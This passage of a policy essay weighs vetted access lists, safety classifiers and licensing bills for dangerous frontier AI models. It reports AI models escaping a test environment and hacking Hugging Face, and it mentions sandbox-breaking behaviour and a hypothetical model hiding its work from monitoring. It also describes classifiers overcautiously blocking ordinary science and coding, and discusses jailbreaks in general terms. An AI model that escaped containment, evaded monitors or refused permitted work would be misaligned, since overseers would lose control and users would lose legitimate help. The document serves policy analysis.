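The head start can also be wasted if defenders can't act on it. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, ports and water utilities need tools that fit their systems and engineers to install them, and that access to a model provides neither. They want governments to pay for much of this, as the US government did for Covid vaccines. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise says trusted access is likely to help when defenders can also prioritize and fix the flaws they find. Kraprayoon and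 Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the companies' programs important but limited in scope. After seven months of Glasswing, a shortage of people to check and fix flaws looks like a bigger constraint than limited access.

### Why not withhold the model, or rely on classifiers?

Sharing a dangerous model only with vetted organizations keeps some of the benefit that would be lost by withholding it from everyone. Without the newer model, Mozilla would have had to use the older one, and the bugs it fixed would still be there when a less careful developer built something equally capable.

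The choice between vetted access and safety classifiers is closer. With classifiers, a developer can sell the model to everyone and block the dangerous requests, as Anthropic has done with Fable since June. Defenders can still do a lot with Anthropic's public models, including reviewing code, finding vulnerabilities in their own source code and patching known problems. But the classifiers may interrupt them when they analyze malware or check whether a flaw is exploitable.

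This second kind of work matters because maintainers are overwhelmed by reports of flaws that might not be real, and the most convincing way to show that a flaw is real is to exploit it. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI scanning project, advises teams to treat any report without a reproducible demonstration as unconfirmed. The project checks every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. So the classifiers hinder the work of confirming flaws, which is where defenders are short of capacity.

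A classifier also can't easily tell a penetration tester from a criminal hacker. Both may ask for a working exploit against a particular server, in the same words. They differ in who they are and whether the server's owner agreed, which a developer learns by checking the customer.

Anthropic's tests show how much vetting changes what a user can do with a model. According to The Hacker News, the company ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the lowest tier of the verification program, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

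These results support the claim that classifiers alone would shut out legitimate testers, and show that Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals, removes little of the blocking on tasks like these. In the Red Team tier, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on Anthropic having vetted the right people, plus whatever monitoring catches afterwards. Defenders who need only a suggested patch can use the scanning option that Anthropic added in August.

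### Does the argument work for biology?

Anthropic expects to face the same problem in other fields where a capability helps both attackers and defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon agree, citing fields such as biology and persuasion, and think adaptation will work similarly there.

The case for early access is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the organizations on the list own the systems that attackers target, and they can fix them. A patch is easy to copy, and once everyone has installed it, the exploit no longer works. The vetted users of a biology model are mostly researchers looking for drugs or studying disease, and they can't remove people's vulnerability to a pathogen in the same way. They might use the time to develop a vaccine, but somebody then has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, while instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous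 stay dangerous.

Ee and Kraprayoon use China's Covid response as an example of a wasted buffer. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few vulnerable old people took them, so many people died when the restrictions ended.

There is still a good case for a list in biology, but for a different reason. The overcautious biology classifiers on Anthropic's public model keep scientists from getting help with ordinary questions, and vetting researchers is a sensible way to restore that help. However, a head start ends when the patches are in place, and a developer would have no comparable point at which to open a biology list to everyone. It might have to keep the list permanently, which would require a much stronger justification for excluding people than a delay of a few months does.

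Developers may eventually be able to match access more closely to a person's work. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method called GRAM that isolates dual-use skills from each other within one model, so that a virologist could use the model's virology skills without getting access to its hacking skills. Training a separate model for each kind of user would be best, but would cost far too much at the frontier. The experiments used models of up to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and one experiment isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It is not yet known whether the separation would hold in a frontier model, which would be much larger.

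### When the danger comes from the model

The case so far rests on the danger of a person misusing the model. CyberScoop reported that in July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Vetting customers would not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing and no customer had asked them to do it.

Limiting access to a list of partners helps a little with the risk that a model acts against its instructions. Fewer people run the model, the developer can watch them more closely, and strange behavior may surface before millions of people depend on it. But the developer's own staff use a model before any partner does, often with few restrictions. And even if a bank is honest and competent, the model could still misbehave inside the bank's systems. The list may even increase the potential damage, because Glasswing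 favors operators of critical infrastructure, where a misbehaving model could do the most harm.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, proposes a three-tier scheme meant to cover all of these risks. In the first tier, anyone could anonymously download small models for learning. The second tier, for research and development models, would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. In the third, only vetted organizations could use frontier models, which would run on a server with full logging.

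A regulator or standards body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the harm it could cause in its field, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. The system would be assigned the highest tier it received on any of these criteria. A hospital-scheduling agent of moderate ability would be in the top tier if it ran for long periods with authority to act on its own, and calling a frontier model "educational" would not lower its tier.

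Toh and Jain state the rule for access as an inequality, X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). X is how widely available the system is, from 0 (nobody can get it) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). The limit B falls as the system's capability (C), autonomy (A) or the potential harm in its domain (D) increases, and rises with demonstrated safety (S). B reaches zero at some maximum capability, above which nobody should build or deploy the system, however carefully they choose its users.

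That ceiling is the most useful part of the proposal for risks from the model itself, because a list can't deal with all of them. But the ceiling comes from a companion proposal, and the paper gives no number for it and no measured values for B, so its curves are only illustrations. A regulator would still have to decide how much autonomy is too much, which is most of the problem. Toh and Jain concede that the science of evaluating models is young, that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that weights leak.

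The scheme is also stricter than what Anthropic and OpenAI do now. Both sell frontier models to the public with the most dangerous functions blocked, while MAIAM would reserve such models for vetted organizations and purposes. MAIAM's formula also doesn't account for time or how many flaws defenders have already fixed. Under the cybersecurity argument, access should widen as defenders patch flaws, even if the model stays the same.

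## The case for broad availability with safeguards

People who favor broad availability mostly accept that a list can be useful for a few weeks. OpenAI went along with one for GPT-5.6. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who argue against restricting releases, concede in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that limiting access might help in the short run. But they object to lists becoming the normal way to release a powerful model.

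OpenAI said the same publicly in June, and Altman told employees that the company didn't consider a government-curated list sustainable in the long term, according to Quartz. When it announced the preview, OpenAI also said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", so it wasn't rejecting government review altogether. OpenAI would profit from selling to everybody, but people with no model to sell make many of the same arguments.

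### Defenders who are not on a list

Project Glasswing had about 200 members by June, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of defenders that Anthropic thought would need tools this good. Everyone else has to wait for patches, which only help with software that a member has examined. No member is likely to examine the billing system that a county hospital commissioned ten years ago, or notice that the hospital's firewall is misconfigured. In October, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing's members had found many flaws but conceded that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

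Security professionals made this complaint after the June 12 order. Two days later, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent the government an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed. They wrote that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

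The letter is better evidence against sudden bans than against lists, because the order had switched off a model that the public was already using. Capdevielle also assumes that attackers already have frontier models, or slightly older ones that are nearly as good. If so, a list holds back only the defenders, but otherwise it holds back attackers too and gives trusted partners a real head start.

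Kapoor and Narayanan offer a historical reason to expect defenders to end up with the advantage. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human can match, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a person still has to work out how to exploit a crash that a fuzzer finds, whereas Mythos Preview often wrote the exploit as well. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

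### Losing customers to rivals

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, bases his argument on competition with China. In June he warned that "an FDA for AI" could cause America to lose the AI race, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He put the American lead at only six to nine months.

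On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within a day passed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a public leaderboard for one kind of coding. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes Sacks as writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." He blamed bans on new data centers and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. The Next Web reported that he also said "permissionless innovation" had won America the internet.

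The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarizes a CNBC report from that same week that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would now need explicit government approval. The White House again denied that the government approves releases.

American developers could lose customers because of a distribution list. A business that can't get the best American model buys or downloads another one, builds its products around it, and may never switch back. If the replacement is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, safety also suffers, because the business goes without the safeguards and monitoring that come with a hosted model.

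However, there is little evidence so far that lists have driven customers away. Companies were already moving to Chinese models before Kimi K3 because the models were cheaper, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The GPT-5.6 preview lasted less than two weeks, too short to explain much of that shift. Sacks's argument is stronger against a list with no end date, or a review that delays every release for months. It is weakest against Anthropic's current arrangement, in which the public can buy the same underlying model with some functions blocked.

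Supporters of broad availability disagree about safeguards. Sacks attacks the safeguards, writing that "woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wants to sell widely because it thinks its safeguards work.

### Preparing society instead of restricting models

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose restrictions for a different reason. They expect them to fail. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because the basic techniques are well known and rivals catch up within months. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then API access to capable models, and keep adding restrictions as the technology spread. If these restrictions were the only defense and they failed, the damage would be worse because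 nobody had prepared for it.

They would put the effort into resilience, the ability of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. In cybersecurity, this means AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies, and rewards for reporting flaws that aren't limited to tech companies' products. In biology, it means better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials and closer tracking of dangerous ones. These measures help regardless of which model an attacker uses, or whether the attacker uses one at all.

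The essay also gives a test for how much justification a restriction needs. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They wrote before the June 12 order, which seems to meet all three criteria. They placed the voluntary testing framework, then only a rumor, low on this scale and thought it could help defenders if the government carried it out well.

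In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected defense and must become central. They predict, as well as prefer, that highly capable models will remain widely available, and this prediction is their best argument. If they are right, a country that relied on distribution lists will have wasted the time the lists gave it to prepare.

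But building resilience takes years and public money. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of doing it, and that restricting a company appeals to politicians partly because the president can do it alone. A short list is also compatible with spending on resilience, and Ee and Kraprayoon want both. So the resilience argument counts against relying on lists, but it doesn't show that a developer should skip one when an unusually dangerous model arrives before hospitals are ready.

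Advocates of open models can go further. A hospital that downloads a model can run it on its own computers without sending private code to a vendor, and nobody can switch the model off. Hosted models can disappear quickly, as Fable 5's users learned in June. But a downloaded model's safeguards are easy to remove, so anyone who wants open weights for frontier models has to rely almost entirely on resilience.

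### Blocking requests instead of customers

For hosted models, a developer can decide which requests to answer instead of which customers to trust. In July, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity work that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
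| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit this work to people it knows are legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

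Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers block anything that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many requests Anthropic knows are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin catches more of the harmful requests that look innocent, and it makes many jailbreaks less useful. A jailbreak that gets a request just past the classifier will usually unlock something inside the margin, such as finding a simple bug, rather than the dangerous work beyond it. The worst jailbreaks are universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behavior at once. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

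By November, the weaker models answering blocked requests were Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. A user whose innocent question is blocked therefore gets a worse answer instead of a refusal, which makes a large margin easier to accept.

Safeguards still interfere with harmless work. In June, security researchers complained that simple tasks such as analyzing code set off the filters, according to an article on the French site Developpez.com, *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flagged even more harmless coding requests. In September, the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, pointed to a footnote in Anthropic's own results for the next version, Fable 5.1. The model scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line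 work, because the cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic has since reduced how often its safeguards block requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

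OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 can pause an answer if a classifier suspects a violation in a high-risk case. A larger model then reviews the whole conversation and decides whether to release the answer. OpenAI can also review the account's other conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a researcher who asked one alarming question.

Supporters of broad release also argue that wide use exposes faults that a short list of users would miss. This argument is convincing when the fault is excessive blocking. OpenAI wanted its preview to show whether legitimate users could do their normal work, but about 20 companies can't reproduce everything that millions of people ask. The argument is less convincing for jailbreaks. The researchers who found the bypass in June worked at Amazon, which was already a Glasswing partner, and a developer can invite more outside testers without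 selling the model to everyone.

"Broad availability" is also fairly narrow for security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Blocking individual requests is a good answer to the fear that lists will deprive the public of AI, but it does much less for the defenders in Stamos's letter.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

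Although Sacks opposes approval before release, he defended the order that took Fable 5 off the market. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had jailbroken the model, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that Amodei refused and that the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks wanted the controls lifted as soon as Anthropic patched the flaw. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a senior White House official had told Politico the controls were "a last resort".

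Anthropic insisted that the bypass was too narrow to justify a recall. Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, treats the adequacy of the safeguards as a factual dispute between the two sides.

Sacks's two positions can be reconciled. A government could let companies release models without permission and still order a recall when someone demonstrates a dangerous defect, much as American regulators do with cars. But that requires an agreed definition of a defect, and in June there wasn't one. Testers can find some jailbreak in any model, so a rule that treated every jailbreak as a defect would take every model off the market.

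Anthropic has been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same trick works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the trick into a working attack.
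- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the trick.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

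By this logic, the June bypass was probably a CJS-0 or close to it. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in the report. But Anthropic ran those tests and helped write the scale after its own product had been shut down, so outsiders have good reason to want independent scoring. Measuring against existing tools also makes a jailbreak of any one model look minor once several companies sell models with the same dangerous skill, even if that skill does a lot of damage.

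*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a similar test but would have government testers at CAISI and the NSA run it. They would reproduce a reported jailbreak and judge how widely it works, whether it survives long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain the jailbreak. The response would match the risk, ranging from a patch, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to a full shutdown. Access would be restricted only occasionally, to remedy a known failure, which is much closer to what opponents of permanent lists want.

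### Results without access to the model

The scanning option that Anthropic added to its Claude Security product in August is a compromise between the two sides. For each flaw, customers get a suggested patch and ratings of the flaw's severity and the model's confidence. A person must approve every patch. Customers who want help applying a patch use the Claude models they already have, so the scan doesn't give them access to Mythos for anything else.

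Anthropic also planned to put Mythos inside other companies' security products. Hospitals and utilities already use such products, and few have staff who could run a penetration test with a raw model. The product would give Mythos a fixed task in the background and return only the result, such as a list of patches. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2 and is open to Anthropic's Enterprise customers who haven't joined the verification program.

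Results-only access is the best answer so far for defenders who aren't on a list, because it gives them what they mostly want, fixed software. But it can also help attackers. Anthropic acknowledges in its July post that people can sometimes build an exploit from a vulnerability report, or just from the patch. Claude Security is for scanning code that the customer owns, but much commercial software contains the same open-source components, so a dishonest customer could learn about flaws in other people's systems by scanning its own code. Results-only access also doesn't suit professional testers, who need to direct the model as they work.

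### When safeguards fail

Supporters of distribution lists reply that safeguards sometimes fail, and that after a broad release anyone can exploit each failure. Outside testers have got past the safeguards on leading models within hours or days, according to CNAS.

A jailbreak matters little for the organizations on a distribution list, because the developer has already relaxed the safeguards for them. A criminal who wanted to use their version of the model would first have to get inside one of those organizations. To misuse a public model, a criminal needs only an account and a jailbreak, which someone else may have posted online.

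A developer can at least repair a hosted model. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but the company built it while Fable 5 was off the market. If the model had stayed on sale, as Anthropic wanted, anyone who knew the technique could have used it in the meantime. That would probably have done little harm in this case. With a more serious jailbreak, an attacker could obtain exploits that would still work after the developer fixed the classifier.

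Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It also invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through the bug-reporting service HackerOne. If an honest researcher finds a jailbreak first, these measures should shorten the time it remains dangerous. Criminals don't report the jailbreaks they find, so Anthropic has to notice their misuse in its own records.

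## The case for a licensing system set by statute

Some critics of the 2026 lists want Congress to write the rules for who gets a dangerous model. They accept restricting access, but they object to a company or a president making that decision alone.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made this argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), three days after the June 12 letter to Anthropic. He thought the Commerce Department had a plausible legal basis for the letter, but concluded that Congress has to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process" if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets.

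Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he described political institutions as very slow. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

### Why not leave the list to a company or a president?

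When Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners, it followed no criteria that anyone outside the company had agreed to and was accountable to no one for the result. Yet it was deciding who could prepare first for a new kind of attack.

Under a rule such as "credible defenders first", somebody still has to decide who is credible. An American company will naturally think of firms whose software Americans use, while people in a smaller country might put their own government's cybersecurity agency first. If the company wants to help democracies defend themselves, it has to decide which governments are democratic enough, and what to do about an ally that is becoming less so. In a country where two groups claim to govern, giving access to either one means taking sides. These are foreign-policy decisions, and they would fall to whichever company happened to have the best model. Anthropic may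 have made them carefully in April, but the next company in that position might not.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues against presidential control. Because the rules are secret, he writes, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It could also demand changes to what a model tells people as a condition of release.

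These are all hypothetical, and Conner offers no evidence that any has happened. He argues that outsiders couldn't find out if one did. There were some real grounds for suspicion in June. Rozenshtein notes that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the controls on Anthropic, and that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking skills. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the second point, but an affected company still had no published standard to hold officials to.

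### Is the voluntary system already a license?

Conner argues that the administration has created "de facto licensing". He says officials now decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounted to a license, but he thinks the export controls on Anthropic, the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to one.

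The administration rejects this. In its fact sheet on the June order, the White House calls the framework voluntary and repeats the disclaimer about licensing. Some evidence suggests that people in the administration meant it. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some wanted a mandatory framework, but Sacks got a voluntary one. Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the language against licensing.

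If a license is permission that somebody can refuse, Conner is right about Anthropic in the second half of June and mostly right about GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for officials before expanding access.

His claim is harder to establish for the months since August, because there is no known case of the government refusing a release under the finished framework or of a leading developer declining to take part. The system may be as voluntary as the White House maintains, or every developer may be too nervous to test whether it is. A statute could help in either case, by protecting companies that decline review if it is optional or by letting them appeal if it is compulsory.

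### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

A developer would have to register with the Commerce Department if it had trained such a model, spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years. It would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The department could not turn away a developer that filed the form and paid the fee, so registration would not be a license.

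The bill does create licenses for the organizations that check the largest developers. A developer with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks, and would report at least every six months.

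Officials could restrict a model only through emergency orders, which the commerce secretary could issue if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

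A secretary could read the power quite broadly, because "imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending", and a risk can be present long before any harm is close.

An order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", or only while certain safeguards were missing. The secretary could therefore use the statute to impose a distribution list, for example by ordering a developer to serve only banks and power companies until its classifiers improved.

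The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it indefinitely by making a new finding each time. At a hearing, the government would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that its evidence was adequate.

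Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so if they had been imposed under the act, they could have ended before a court reviewed them. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but provisional orders would go only to the developer and certain committees of Congress.

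Conner worries most about a president acting alone, and the bill partly addresses this. Its emergency process would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed for that reason outside the process. But the president could give a different reason, such as denying technology to China, or give none, as in the June 12 letter. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was the real reason.

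The bill also leaves the decision with the president's appointees. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but would appoint that under secretary and could ignore the advice. Congress would require the administration to give reasons and meet deadlines, but Conner doesn't trust this administration.

Three state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028. None of the three licenses the organizations that receive a model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as targets of the bill's preemption clause, which would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

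According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws on model development for three years. The corresponding clause in the FRONTIER Act has no end date. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, says the bill also drops the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. An employee could report a dangerous incident to the government in confidence, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for doing so.

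The bill is now H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in early September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had been pushing for the committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). There has been no sign of a House vote on H.R. 9925 since.

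### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off a user, stop a model from running, or shut it down. It would cover systems that would take more than $100 million in rented computing power to train, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. This bill also appears not to have become law.

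*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill would allow an order only after the secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, decided that an incident had already occurred outside testing. Such incidents could include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million in economic damage.

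The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with models that misbehave. It might also cover a model that follows a criminal's instructions, since the developer didn't intend the attack, but only once the damage was large enough. Officials couldn't use it to stop criminals from getting access to a capable model. It's also unclear whether the Hugging Face hack would qualify, because the models were still in testing when they escaped.

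An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and it could cut off particular users instead of the whole model. But the bill sets no end date for an order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail.

### A gate before release

Both bills would let a developer release a model without anyone's approval. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants a stricter system in which models must pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outside testers would check for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic previously backed transparency laws like California's, but Amodei now thinks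 they are not enough.

The idea of licensing frontier models is older than Glasswing. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how licenses could apply to the data center, the training run and the release. A cloud company could need a license to host the training of powerful models, and the developer could need one to train a model there and another to sell it. Smith, then a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned against regulating release alone, because a rival state could steal a model from a poorly secured data center before anyone applied to release it.

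A release gate could also have stages. A public testing institute, with a legal right to examine the strongest models, would refer a dangerous one to a regulator independent of both the developer and the White House. The regulator would first allow access for a list of partners chosen under published criteria, then allow public release once the safeguards proved effective or defenders could counter the model's dangerous capabilities. The developer would still run the model and could refuse a customer, but it would no longer write the criteria. Neither bill creates a regulator like this.

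Conner describes safeguards more than a complete design. Congress might give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, and any use of that power would have to be disclosed and could be challenged in court. He also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. The Supreme Court ruled out simpler legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so an override would probably take a new law, which the president could veto. Conner would apply the safeguards whatever legal authority an administration used, which would close the FRONTIER Act's gap for restrictions imposed on other grounds.

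| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Conner's safeguards | Staged release gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a restriction | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident outside testing | A national security risk, with no threshold given | An attempt to release a frontier model |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary, through CISA | The president | An independent regulator |
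| On what evidence | A preliminary judgment, then a written finding | A determination that the incident happened | Not specified, but officials must disclose the restriction | Tests by outsiders |
| For how long | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No end date | Temporarily | Until the model passes |
| What appeal | A hearing, then a federal court in Washington | A petition, and review by a federal appeals court | The courts | Congress would have to choose |
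| Who may override it | The courts | The courts | The courts and possibly Congress | Congress would have to choose |

### One model under each design

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March that can break into a well-defended bank without human help. The model crosses the National Security Agency's classified threshold, and its training used far more than 10²⁶ operations. It has not hurt anyone, and the developer wants to sell it to everyone on April 1, with classifiers to block dangerous requests.

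Under Trump's June order, a developer can show its model to the government for up to 30 days and then choose the first partners together with officials. No rule sets how long access stays limited to the partners on the list. The order carries no penalty for skipping this process, but a developer that skips it has to guess whether an export-control letter will follow.

Under the FRONTIER Act, passing the NSA's threshold has no legal effect. The developer must publish a report on the model's risks, but may do so on the day of release. Suppose the developer's verifier then finds that the classifiers are easy to bypass and that the danger is imminent. The verifier has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. In this example, the secretary issues a provisional order on April 5 limiting the model to banks and software companies.

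The developer has ten days, until April 15, to request a hearing. If it requests one on the last day, the secretary must rule by May 15, and the provisional order lapses on May 20 at the latest. Before it lapses, the secretary can issue a final order for another 90 days, and the developer can go to court only after that final order is issued. If the developer fixes the classifiers sooner, it can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

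The AI Kill Switch Act triggers no action in April, because a dangerous skill does not count as an incident. If the model hides some of its work from a customer's monitoring system on June 1, Homeland Security can order the developer to suspend the model that day. The developer has until June 3 to ask for reconsideration and until July 31 to go to the appeals court. The suspension continues in the meantime unless the department or the court lifts it.

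Under Conner's safeguards, the president restricts the model, announces the restriction, and faces a lawsuit and perhaps a vote in Congress. Conner leaves lawmakers to settle the details that would determine whether this model is dangerous enough to restrict and whether "temporary" means two weeks or a year.

With a release gate, the developer can't sell the model on April 1. The regulator tests it first, finds the weak classifiers and approves a list of banks and software companies. The commerce secretary would have ordered the same list, but this one is in place before any criminal has tried the model.

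The main difference between the FRONTIER Act and a system that requires approval before release is the effect of government delay. Under the Act, a dangerous model stays on sale until the secretary acts, while a slow approval process would keep even a harmless model off the market. Requiring approval looks safer for a model like Mythos Preview, whose developer knew about the danger before release, but it would mostly add delay for the many models that turn out to be harmless.

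### Slow agencies and large firms

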